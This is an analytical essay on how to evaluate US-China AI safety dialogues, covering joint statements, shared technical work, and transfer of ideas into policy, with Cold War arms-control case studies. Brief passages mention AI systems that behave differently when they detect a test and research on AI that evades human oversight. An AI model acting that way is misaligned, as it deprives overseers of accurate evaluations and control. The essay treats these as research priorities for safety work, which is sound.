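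Once Bengio and Yao are widely known to be worried, a fifth statement does little to publicize their concern. New signatories can show that the concern has reached other institutions. The new signatories in Shanghai included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which, according to Concordia AI, has an important role in China's safety evaluation and standard-setting.

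For a list of research topics, such as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the useful test is instead whether anyone does the research.

### Who could carry it out?

A joint statement can be precise and demanding even when none of its signatories has the power to do what it calls for. The coder should therefore record, beside each appeal, how many signatories could carry it out, even in part.

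Most IDAIS appeals would get a low number, because the signatories are mainly professors and heads of institutes, and only governments can license models or build an international inspectorate. Some of the exceptions are in the Beijing statement, which called on AI developers to spend a third of their research and development money on safety. Its signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Unlike a philosopher who signs such an appeal, Zhang was asking this of his own company, so an outsider could reasonably write to Zhipu and ask what share it spends on safety.

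Even people who have the power to keep a promise may not keep it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and other AI companies made promises that would do well on the first four questions. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from its models before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that compliance was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled the commitments. By the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, this at least suggests that the companies had promised something they weren't already doing.

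A dialogue could also ask the scientists it invites to promise something within their own control. Nearly all of them could do this, though few can bring about a treaty. A professor could promise to test a named model against one of the Beijing red lines and publish the result by a certain date. A company researcher could promise to show the statement to whoever approves releases and report the answer. These promises would look modest next to an appeal for global governance, but an outsider could find out within a year who had kept them.

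## Tracing the technical work that follows a meeting

When scientists who signed a joint statement go on to test a model together, outsiders can read the method and repeat the test instead of judging only the statement's wording. The work is also hard to fake, because it takes months of staff time, money, and often permission to use a model or enter a building.

### Six kinds of follow-up

The table orders the kinds of technical follow-up from those that take the least effort to those that take the most. The order is rough, since a serious joint paper can easily take more effort than a careless shared test set.

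| Follow-up | What it takes | What an outsider can check | The cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | A few days of two or three people's time | Whether later papers from both countries use the definitions | A translation of an existing glossary |
| Research agenda | A meeting and some weeks of drafting | Whether anyone works on the listed problems | A list of what everyone was already doing |
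| Joint paper | Months of work by several researchers | The method, the data and who did which part | A survey article with foreign names added |
| Shared test set | Months of work, and each side shows what it tests for | A sample of the questions and the scores | Questions that every model already passes |
| Joint evaluation of a model | Staff, computing power, access to the model and the risk of a bad result | Whether a third laboratory gets the same result | An obsolete or harmless model |
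| Access to a site or system | Permission from a government or company, and the risk of leaking secrets | The visitors' own measurements | A guided tour without instruments |

The first two rows are mostly what *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately. The other rows are usually collaboration, in which parties do the work together. A new dialogue may sensibly begin with a glossary, but if the same people are still writing glossaries five years later, they are either unwilling or unable to go further.

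### How to search for it

An outsider can start with the list of participants and collect each person's papers, grants and projects with people in the other country, from perhaps three years before the meeting to three years after. The search needs to cover both languages and include the papers' acknowledgements, where authors sometimes mention the workshop where they met.

Several things can distort the count. Many Chinese researchers share a name once it is in Latin letters, so the outsider has to match institutions as well. A paper can look international because one professor has posts in both Beijing and California, even if no foreign colleague worked on it. If a paper appears two months after the meeting, its authors probably started it before the meeting. Reports with very long author lists distort the count most. A report with 100 authors adds 4,950 pairs of co-authors, and most of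 those pairs may never have exchanged an email, so it is best to leave such reports out.

The outsider then needs a comparison group of researchers who didn't attend but have similar jobs, seniority and foreign contacts. Suppose 20 participants published 4 joint safety papers before the meeting and 12 after it, while 20 similar researchers went from 4 to 8. The participants' total rose by 4 more than the other group's. But if papers appear at random, the standard error of that difference is about 5, so the difference could easily be due to luck.

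The numbers from a single meeting will seldom show whether it led to later technical work, so an outsider has to read the papers and ask their authors how the work began. Even a large difference between attendees and non-attendees might exist only because the organisers invited people who already wanted foreign collaborators. People who were invited but missed the meeting make a better comparison group, though there will rarely be many of them.

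### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

One Cold War project left unusually good evidence of this kind. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1986 the United States still hadn't ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit and argued that a complete test ban would be impossible to verify, but many American seismologists disagreed.

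In May 1986, the Soviet physicist Evgeniy Velikhov and Frank von Hippel of Princeton held a workshop in Moscow on a nuclear test ban. At the workshop, Velikhov met Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. A few days later, on 28 May, NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a paper by American and Soviet members of the team, reports that American researchers had the first station running in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) records that on the same day the Soviet leadership formally endorsed the project and told the Academy to assemble a team.

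The Americans began by using portable seismometers to find sites with little background vibration. For the permanent stations, workers drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where instruments could pick up much weaker signals. The equipment took 250 readings a second. Soviet staff lived at the stations in trailers, with diesel generators in case the power lines failed. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated first-year costs at $2.4 million, and private foundations paid most of the American share.

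The first data from the stations next to the Soviet test site lacked any Soviet nuclear explosions, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing. Jonathan Berger, one of the project's leaders, still told the Los Angeles Times that he was "very pleased" with the amount of data (*Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*, 1986).

The American half of the project went less smoothly. When three Soviet seismologists came to choose sites in November 1986, the Reagan administration wouldn't let them visit the proposed sites unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. They had to choose from material their American colleagues gave them instead. The Soviet authorities also kept the Americans off the military test site itself.

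In September 1987, the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the Soviet site while three members of Congress and a group of reporters watched. About two minutes before one blast, the recorder began to move, and many of those present thought somebody had fired early. A seismologist from San Diego immediately recognized a distant earthquake. The explosion went off on schedule, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later. Critics of a test ban had claimed that seismologists might confuse earthquakes with explosions, so the unplanned earthquake made the demonstration more convincing.

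The scientists repeated the experiment in Nevada in April 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* reports that Velikhov joked, "The Soviets are watching," as he studied a seismograph 130 miles from the blast.

The fullest account of the results is Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the project. Three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could reliably detect explosions of about 10 tons, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit, and could locate an explosion to within 3 to 5 kilometres.

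The project also helped explain the accusations of cheating. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves that reach their instruments. The rock in Kazakhstan absorbs less of the waves' energy than the rock in Nevada, so at the same distance a Soviet explosion produced waves more than twice as strong as an equally large American one. Anyone who applied a formula based on Nevada tests to Soviet tests would overestimate their size. After the two governments measured a nuclear explosion at each site in 1988, specialists from both countries concluded that tests at the Kazakh site had never exceeded 150 kilotons.

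How much of this was new? Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of it, including the difference between the rocks. The project mainly gave politicians and the public a demonstration they could follow, and left opponents of a test ban with a weaker technical argument. (Pilipenko works at the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet side, so he has some reason to be generous about its importance, which makes this admission more believable.)

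The project left other traces. The US National Science Foundation paid for researchers to analyse the Kazakh data, according to a grant record on Grantome, even though the Pentagon official Richard Perle had publicly criticised the project. In August 1988 the two governments began their own verification experiment with a nuclear explosion in Nevada, which the Los Angeles Times previewed in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. A 1990 protocol to the 1974 treaty let each country use three seismic stations on the other's territory. This arrangement closely resembled the NRDC network, but that doesn't prove the negotiators copied it.

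### A warhead off Yalta

On the flight home from Nevada, Cochran and Velikhov decided to take on a harder problem next. Nuclear cruise missiles on ships were holding up arms control talks, partly because critics doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to run experiments on verification but hadn't run any.

Soviet scientists disagreed about whether radiation detectors would work. One academician claimed they could find a warhead from kilometres away, while a joint study by American and Soviet scientists put the distance at tens of metres. Settling the question required a real warhead. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that before spending $70,000 on detectors, he asked Velikhov to promise him a warhead. He also reports, at third hand, that Mikhail Gorbachev had to overrule the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory to provide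 it.

The experiment took place on 5 July 1989 aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta with a single nuclear missile in its launch tubes. The Americans placed a germanium detector, which identifies materials by the energy of their gamma rays, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. They had brought two detectors, but one broke on the journey.

The Soviet hosts allowed the Americans ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. The Americans collected about 24 minutes of data by adding a few "setup" and "calibration" periods. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the readings showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon. They thought the detector would probably have worked from 4 metres away.

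The Soviet teams had mixed results. Two helicopters with neutron detectors picked up the plutonium from about 70 metres. A detector in a truck on a neighbouring ship couldn't distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the *Slava*'s steel, and another truck on shore found nothing. When the two groups compared data in Moscow and Washington, they agreed that all these methods would have difficulty detecting a shielded warhead, or one near a ship's reactor.

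An event staged for show would probably not have included two failures by the host country's own scientists and a list of ways to defeat the method. The experiment also showed why governments are nervous about granting access. The Americans concluded that their readings were too brief to reveal the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had identified the warhead's general type by comparing the readings with a library of American designs. He didn't think this harmed Soviet security. Still, the hosts had released data without knowing how much a well-equipped rival could learn from it. An AI company that shared detailed test results would face the same uncertainty.

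It isn't clear that the experiment changed policy. Five months later, General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, rejected a proposal to move such weapons ashore, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify their removal. In 1991 both countries promised to move them ashore anyway, without joint verification. Cochran thinks the physics mattered less than the demonstration, since politicians who ignore a scholarly report may pay attention to scientists on a warship.

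### What the AI meetings have produced

No AI dialogue between rivals has publicly produced anything close to this. The largest piece of shared work is the Singapore Consensus, which belongs in the second row of the table. SCAI's web page for the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists spurring international research collaboration as one of its aims.

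The Singapore AI Safety Institute's second edition followed a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The first edition divided research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The second adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because attempts to prevent harm have not been enough. It also gives more weight to models that anyone can download and to AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

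The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others come from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes and from CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, but none come from an American government body. All four scientists who convened the first IDAIS round are on the steering committee, so their agreement is to be expected.

The executive summary expresses the hope that the consensus "can inform research funding", but it doesn't name a project or grant that came out of the first edition. That is a weak record after a year, though research often takes longer. The contributor list gives outsiders a good starting point for finding later work. They could pick a narrow priority, such as checking whether someone can retrain a downloadable model to restore dangerous knowledge that its developer removed. By mid-2028, they could see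 whether contributors from different countries have published on it together, and whether those co-authors had worked together before 2025.

AI safety institutes have done work that falls further down the table. According to Bucknall and colleagues, their international network ran a pilot testing exercise using *Inspect*, a British software tool, and *Moonshot*, a Singaporean one. This is real technical work, but China was not a founding member of the network. Allies already share secrets far more sensitive than test scores, so their joint testing is weak evidence of what rivals would do. The United States and China have planned an exchange of testing practices, which would be a more demanding step.

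Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers are common, which makes it harder to tell whether a meeting led to one. Data from Bucknall and colleagues, which run to 2022, show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and stayed ahead. All of this came before the first IDAIS round, so IDAIS cannot have caused it. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author.

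An outsider could easily give a dialogue too much credit for a joint paper. IAPS cites the well-known "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, as a sign that academics in both countries are worried. It came out in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS round, so its authors had almost certainly started writing before they met at Ditchley Park. The paper also makes an argument about policy and research priorities rather than reporting an experiment that the two sides ran together.

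### What rivals could work on safely

Some topics produce little joint work because the work would be dangerous. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the work might make AI systems everywhere more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about the hardware or its security |
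| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | Someone uses them to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon | The test itself contains sensitive knowledge |

They judge the first two easier for rivals than the last two. Verification can be fairly safe when inspectors only confirm a claim that everyone has already heard. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The KGB officer's ten-minute limit was a cruder version of the same idea, and the Livermore analysis suggests such limits can be too generous. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against back doors by developing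 the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

A safe topic is useful only if both countries care about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and other bodies for shared concerns. It reports strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of users not being told enough about how a system works. Both countries also favoured using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of people. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model evaluations, and weak on privacy.

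"Moderate" can hide a large practical difference. The question in American documents was whether AI makes it easier to build a chemical weapon than the internet alone does. A Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Two laboratories could both claim to test for chemical risks while one measured what a user could achieve and the other whether the model refused to answer.

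These findings are also becoming dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that the government has since rescinded. They settled disagreements about how to code the documents by discussion and didn't calculate how often coders agreed.

The two studies share an author, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS. Neither lists an author at a Chinese institution. That doesn't make them wrong, but a Chinese team might worry about different secrets, so it would be good for one to draw up its own list of safe topics.

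Together, these sources suggest that the easiest joint projects would concern reliability or a common definition of an incident. Such projects would be worth having, but a successful project on reliability may not lead to one on biological weapons. IAPS offers some more ambitious options that it thinks would leak little sensitive information, including methods for detecting abnormal behavior in AI systems and technical details of tests for AI that evades human oversight. Work on such tests is probably a better sign of substance than another study of reliability, because it addresses the loss of control that IDAIS scientists say they fear.

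### Joint papers without safety value, and work the law prevents

A joint paper can pass every check so far without making anyone safer. The label "safety" is applied broadly, and some methods that make a model easier to control also make it a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer, did both. A paper on such a method might even increase the danger that the dialogue was meant to reduce.

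An outsider should ask what somebody can now do that they couldn't before. A joint paper that describes a new test is more valuable if a company outside the project runs the test, and more valuable still if the company delays or repairs a model because of the result. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 report states that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. If so, some dialogues would do more good by persuading developers to use those methods than by producing new ones.

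A lack of joint work can also be misleading. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese laboratory may not have the hardware for a large shared experiment. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics typically have to follow national guidance on working with rival countries, which can mean checking sanctions lists for foreign partners and consulting a list of controlled goods. A cautious university might refuse a harmless project to avoid the paperwork.

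AI researchers can avoid some of these restrictions by running the same published test on their own computers and comparing the scores, because they don't have to ship chips or exchange models.

When participants blame the law for a lack of results, an outsider can ask to see the licence application or the letter from the university's lawyers, and ask whether anyone designed a smaller project that the rules allow. The Soviet seismologists did this in 1986 when they chose the Nevada sites without seeing them. If participants have complained about export controls for three years and never applied for a licence or tried a smaller project, the controls probably aren't the main obstacle.

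## Tracing ideas and people from the meeting into official policy

If two laboratories discover that a popular AI model will help users plan cyberattacks, the discovery makes people safer only once someone who controls or regulates the model acts on it. That person is often an official who did not attend the meeting where the laboratories agreed to work together.

Transfer is the movement of ideas or people from an unofficial dialogue into official policy, roughly what Kaye calls transmission. In the 1960s John Burton, a pioneer of unofficial workshops, expected it to happen by itself because his participants were close to decision makers and their solutions would be obvious. According to Carson's *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (2012), organisers took about a decade to realise they had to plan for transfer.

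People involved in unofficial talks find it hard to show that ideas from those talks have reached official policy. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, interviewed 31 people who had joined, organised or funded talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria, and held workshops with 25 more. Participants gave some examples of success, but with little detail, and they often doubted that they had made much difference. Paffenholz and Hashem suggest asking what is being transferred, to whom, and how. An organiser who replies "we raised awareness in Washington" hasn't really answered any of these questions.

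### Following an idea into government

Suppose that in March an unofficial dialogue proposes that the American and Chinese navies warn each other before testing AI-controlled drones near each other's ships. In November the two governments announce a similar rule. The organisers will naturally think they helped, and an outsider can check this in four steps.

The outsider should first find the earliest dated text, in either language, that contains the idea. If an article in a Chinese naval journal proposed drone warnings two years before the dialogue's participants did, the idea didn't originate in the dialogue, though the Americans may still have learned of it there.

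Next, somebody must have taken the idea to a person with authority. To show this, the outsider needs the official's name or at least a job title, a date, and some sign that the official read or heard the proposal, not just a claim that the participants are well connected. In the United States, a journalist can request an official's emails and meeting records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government can withhold secret records. China has no equivalent law that covers its navy's correspondence, so the evidence for the Chinese half of the chain will nearly always be weaker.

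Official policy must also have changed after the idea reached officials. If the American navy was already giving such warnings, the November announcement only described existing practice. The outsider should also look for other ways the governments could have got the idea. Navies already have rules for meeting each other at sea, and an officer could have extended them to include drone warnings. A near-collision in August might also explain the timing better than a paper from March does.

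### Evidence a claim needs and evidence that nearly proves it

Some evidence must exist if the claim is true, but finding it does little to prove the claim. For instance, the proposal must have come before the policy, but so did hundreds of other proposals. Political scientists call this a hoop test, and failing it rules out the claim. Other evidence, which they call a smoking gun, would nearly prove the claim but is usually missing even when the claim is true. An example would be a ministry memo that recommends the drone rule and attaches the dialogue's paper.

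The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 20 percent chance that the dialogue influenced the policy.

| What the outsider finds | Probability if the dialogue had influence | Probability if it had none | New chance that it had influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant briefed a responsible official before the change | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| No such briefing took place | 5% | 50% | 2% |
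| An internal memo credits the dialogue's paper | 20% | 1% | 83% |
| No such memo comes to light | 80% | 99% | 17% |

Most organisers who claim influence offer evidence like that in the first row, which should change an outsider's view only slightly. The fact that nobody has found a memo is even weaker evidence against influence, because governments rarely publish such memos.

An unusual detail shared by a dialogue's draft and an official policy can be nearly conclusive evidence of copying, even without secret documents. If a typing error in the draft set the notice navies should give at 53 hours, and the official rule also sets it at 53, somebody almost certainly copied it. Unusual definitions and oddly specific numbers can serve the same purpose. A general principle such as "humans should stay in control" is hard to trace because many people might have written it independently.

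### What helped transfer in Israeli-Palestinian talks

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) offers the best comparison of successful and unsuccessful transfer. It examines four unofficial initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians on water and Jerusalem, all of which relied mainly on working with influential people. The initiatives helped negotiators learn things they could use, which affected the process of negotiation more than what the negotiators agreed.

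Çuhadar found only one occasion when an initiative affected the outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their plan for transfer effectively, the official negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. We can't tell from one success which of these conditions mattered most, but the organisers controlled only the first.

Çuhadar also found that transfer worked less well when people and ideas reached one side's negotiators but not the other's. In AI talks, for example, American officials might receive a proposal that "both sides" worked out, while Chinese officials have never heard of it. The Americans might then present it as common ground, and the Chinese might suspect a trick.

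Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, catalogued 79 unofficial initiatives between 1992 and 2004 and consulted about forty people who ran such work. These organisers' favourite way of reaching governments was to invite people with political influence or expertise. Yet most organisers had only a vague idea of what participants would do back home, and showed little interest in how officials made decisions. Çuhadar and Dayton conclude that inviting influential people isn't enough, and that somebody also has to visit the mediators, work closely with particular negotiators, or get participants into the official talks as advisers.

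An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem passed information and ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit in 2000. The mediators tried some of the ideas in the negotiations. This was an unusually direct transfer, though the summit ended without an agreement.

Choosing participants involves a trade-off that specialists call the autonomy dilemma. People close to a government can deliver ideas to it more easily, but are less likely to have ideas that are new to it. For example, a recently retired Chinese general might get a proposal to the right official within a week, while a young computer scientist in Shanghai might have a better proposal but nobody to send it to.

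A proposal for a joint agreement also needs official talks that can take it up. One participant in the Syrian talks told Paffenholz and Hashem, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." The official US-China AI talks lapsed for two years after Geneva, so during that time even an excellent proposal had no official negotiations to feed into. It could still have changed what either government did alone, and an outsider should check for that as well.

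Ideas from unofficial meetings can reach official policy, so an outsider shouldn't treat every claim that they did as boasting. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, concludes that three unofficial initiatives between white South Africans and the banned African National Congress contributed substantive ideas directly to official decisions about whether to negotiate.

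### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The most famous claim that an idea passed from one rival to another concerns the counterintuitive argument that defending a country against nuclear missiles can make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's. A defence that can stop 200 missiles would be little use against an attack by all 1,000, but it could stop all 200 that survived. The country that fears such a strike therefore has a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire before it loses them.

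According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists told Soviet scientists in 1964 that missile defences wouldn't stop a determined attacker and would set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit such defences. The senior Soviet scientists involved included Lev Artsimovich, who led his country's research on nuclear fusion. Both groups had repeated chances to discuss the subject at the Pugwash Conferences and at smaller Soviet-American meetings.

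Three years later, the Soviet government still disagreed. The premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London in February 1967 that he didn't think a system for preventing attack was a cause of the arms race. In June he met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, where the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged him to accept limits on missile defence, and he angrily refused. But in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each site.

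In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews to study changes in Soviet policy on missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces. He concludes that activists and scientists working across borders "at times played a crucial role" because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. A review in *Physics Today* calls his argument powerful, but his publisher acknowledges that many observers have thought the influence of such groups negligible.

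On missile defence, the claim passes the hoop tests. The Americans made the argument years before Soviet policy changed, to scientists with good access to the Soviet leadership. But the leadership could have got the same idea elsewhere. McNamara had put the case for limits to Kosygin in person. Andrei Sakharov, who wasn't one of the Soviet Pugwash scientists, also wrote to the leadership in July 1967, urging it to accept an American offer to hold back on missile defence. He may have picked up the argument from colleagues who had met the Americans, or worked it out for himself.

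Soviet leaders may instead have signed without accepting the argument. They were building an expensive defence around Moscow that American missiles could probably overwhelm. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would build a defence with better technology. A leader who still believed that defence was perfectly moral might have been glad to give up most of the Moscow defence to stop the American one.

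Politburo records could help separate these explanations. Evangelista's case would be much stronger if they showed the leaders worrying that defences would drive both countries to build more missiles, and weaker if the leaders discussed only money and the American lead. But such records are scarce. According to notes from a 1994 interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, he had worked in the Soviet archives but there was "not as much there as one might hope".

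The two explanations also overlap. The American scientists argued in 1964, among other things, that missile defences wouldn't work against a determined enemy. If Soviet scientists repeated this at home, they may have helped persuade their leaders that the Moscow system was a waste of money. In that case, a historian who names cost as the explanation would be crediting the scientists without knowing it.

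The argument seems to have lasted among Soviet scientists. After President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, Velikhov set up a committee of scientists, which studied the programme and advised Moscow not to copy it. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* reports that the committee recommended much cheaper countermeasures. Again, the advice made sense both to people who feared an arms race and to people who wanted to save money.

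It is therefore reasonable to believe that the meetings made Soviet leaders more willing to limit missile defences. The evidence doesn't show that the treaty depended on the meetings.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That single sentence is the closest AI diplomacy has come to an ABM Treaty. The two presidents didn't define control, prohibit any particular system or arrange for anyone to verify compliance.

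A Track II dialogue had reached the same conclusion earlier. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in early 2024, the organisers of the dialogue with Tsinghua reported a common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that they had worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to discuss such questions directly. Their claim is that they helped prepare for official talks in general, and it can't refer to the Lima statement, which was still months away.

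AI Safety in China credits the statement to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 instead. The two accounts are compatible, since an idea could have gone from the Track II dialogue to Geneva and from there to Lima. But no published document shows either step.

The American government certainly had other sources for the idea, because it was already American policy. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The Track II dialogue began before 2022, so its American members might have influenced the review. But the organisers don't mention any such influence or say when the common understanding was reached.

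It is harder to explain why Beijing agreed in November to something it hadn't publicly accepted in May. The dialogue could have mattered most here. Fu Ying, the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre, is a former vice foreign minister, and few people would be better placed to assure Chinese officials that the American proposal wasn't a trap. But what she or her colleagues told them isn't public. Chinese leaders may equally have decided that agreeing had no downside for them, or that a departing American president deserved a small success at his last meeting with Xi.

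On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass and Edelman discussed their seven years in the dialogue, but neither mentioned the nuclear statement. They had an obvious opportunity to take credit for it, so their silence is evidence that they don't think they can, but only slight evidence, because discretion about such things is part of their job.

The claim that the dialogue helped hasn't failed a hoop test, but nobody has produced a smoking gun. Even if participants did brief the responsible officials, the claim's probability would rise only from 20 percent to about 28 percent, using the table's invented numbers and counting the missing memo.

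Neither country is publicly known to have changed any practice as a result. The statement was narrower than existing American policy, since it covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. Chinese nuclear procedures are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed, but China had never announced a plan to let a machine decide. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's centre was still proposing that the two countries add detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks. He also thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic.

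The statement may still have had some value, because each government now knows that the other's leader has publicly accepted the principle. An official in either country who wanted to automate a launch decision would also have to explain why the principle no longer applied.

### Participants who take office

Ideas can also enter a government when people who took part in a dialogue take official posts. In a 2010 chapter of *Track II Diplomacy* on unofficial talks between Americans and Iranians, DiMaggio reported that several American participants held key posts in the Obama administration. One of these dialogues met 14 times between 2002 and 2008. In 2005 its members wrote a joint paper on how to begin official discussions and gave it to selected senior officials in Washington and Tehran, without publishing it.

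Most of the Iranian reformers who had attended these meetings later faced censure, and some faced prosecution. So in 2010 the Americans had people in office who knew the other side, while many of their Iranian counterparts couldn't travel freely. This was an extreme case of the lopsided transfer that Çuhadar warns about. DiMaggio judged that the talks had little effect on official policy.

Five years later, Iran and six other countries reached a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa writes that some people involved on both sides, at the negotiating table and in the capitals, had attended Track II meetings. He thinks these meetings probably didn't cause the deal, but "most certainly" helped the negotiators start with some understanding of each other's concerns. Because his university had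 hosted such talks, his concession that they probably didn't cause the deal is more persuasive than his claim that they helped. Still, anyone who stopped tracking the talks in 2010 would have missed their most important effect.

A list of alumni in high office is weak evidence that a dialogue influenced policy. Suppose a dialogue invites 20 former officials from the American party that is out of power, the party wins the next election, and 8 of them get jobs in the new administration. If 40 percent of similar former officials who never attended also get jobs, the dialogue probably just invited people who were already likely to return to government.

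A more useful question is what these people did in office that their colleagues wouldn't have done. A former participant might have called someone they met at the dialogue, corrected a false claim about Chinese AI policy in a briefing, or put a proposal from the dialogue on an official agenda. They may need to have done their thinking before taking office. Edelman explains on the podcast that serving officials don't have time to develop 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on people outside government to work out the options.

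### Why organisers overclaim and officials underreport

Organisers have to persuade foundations to pay for the next meeting. In the Israeli-Palestinian case, Çuhadar and Dayton found that competition for money discouraged organisers from working together. Several groups may each claim credit for the same policy in their funding applications. Even honest organisers may overestimate their influence, because they remember their participants finding the right wording but weren't in the ministry when many other people suggested something similar.

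Confidentiality makes these claims hard to check. DiMaggio explains that participants prefer a low profile, so their success stories "are not revealed or celebrated". This may well be true, but an organiser with no successes could say the same. A funder can reasonably ask to hear about one success in confidence, with enough detail to check it with the official concerned.

Officials have the opposite incentive. Jones quotes George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, who feared that unofficial talks would confuse other governments about the US position. More than once, he had his diplomats tell a foreign government that the US government was not involved in a particular initiative. Officials may also want the credit for themselves or their minister, or may forget where they first heard an idea. In AI policy they have another reason to keep quiet, since few American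 officials would want to tell Congress that a rule came out of a meeting with Chinese experts, and Chinese officials would be similarly reluctant to credit a Washington think tank.

Officials may even deny contacts they approved. The British prime minister John Major told Parliament that talking to the Provisional IRA would turn his stomach, although his government had already begun secret discussions with it through intermediaries. Officials would often deny outside influence whether or not it existed, so their denials are almost worthless as evidence.

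It is better for an outsider to look for people speaking against their own interest than to average the two accounts. An organiser might admit that a policy would have happened anyway, or an official might volunteer that an idea came from outside. Organisers can help by recording when each official received a proposal and what the official said was wrong with it. An official who objects that a specific paragraph would be illegal has probably read the paper, whereas praise may only be politeness.

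### When governments adopt an idea and the danger remains

Even perfect evidence of transfer would show only that a government adopted an idea. The 1993 Oslo Accord is perhaps the clearest example of transfer. Unofficial talks between Israeli academics and people close to the PLO turned into official negotiations and then a signed agreement, but within eight years the peace process had collapsed and the second Intifada had begun.

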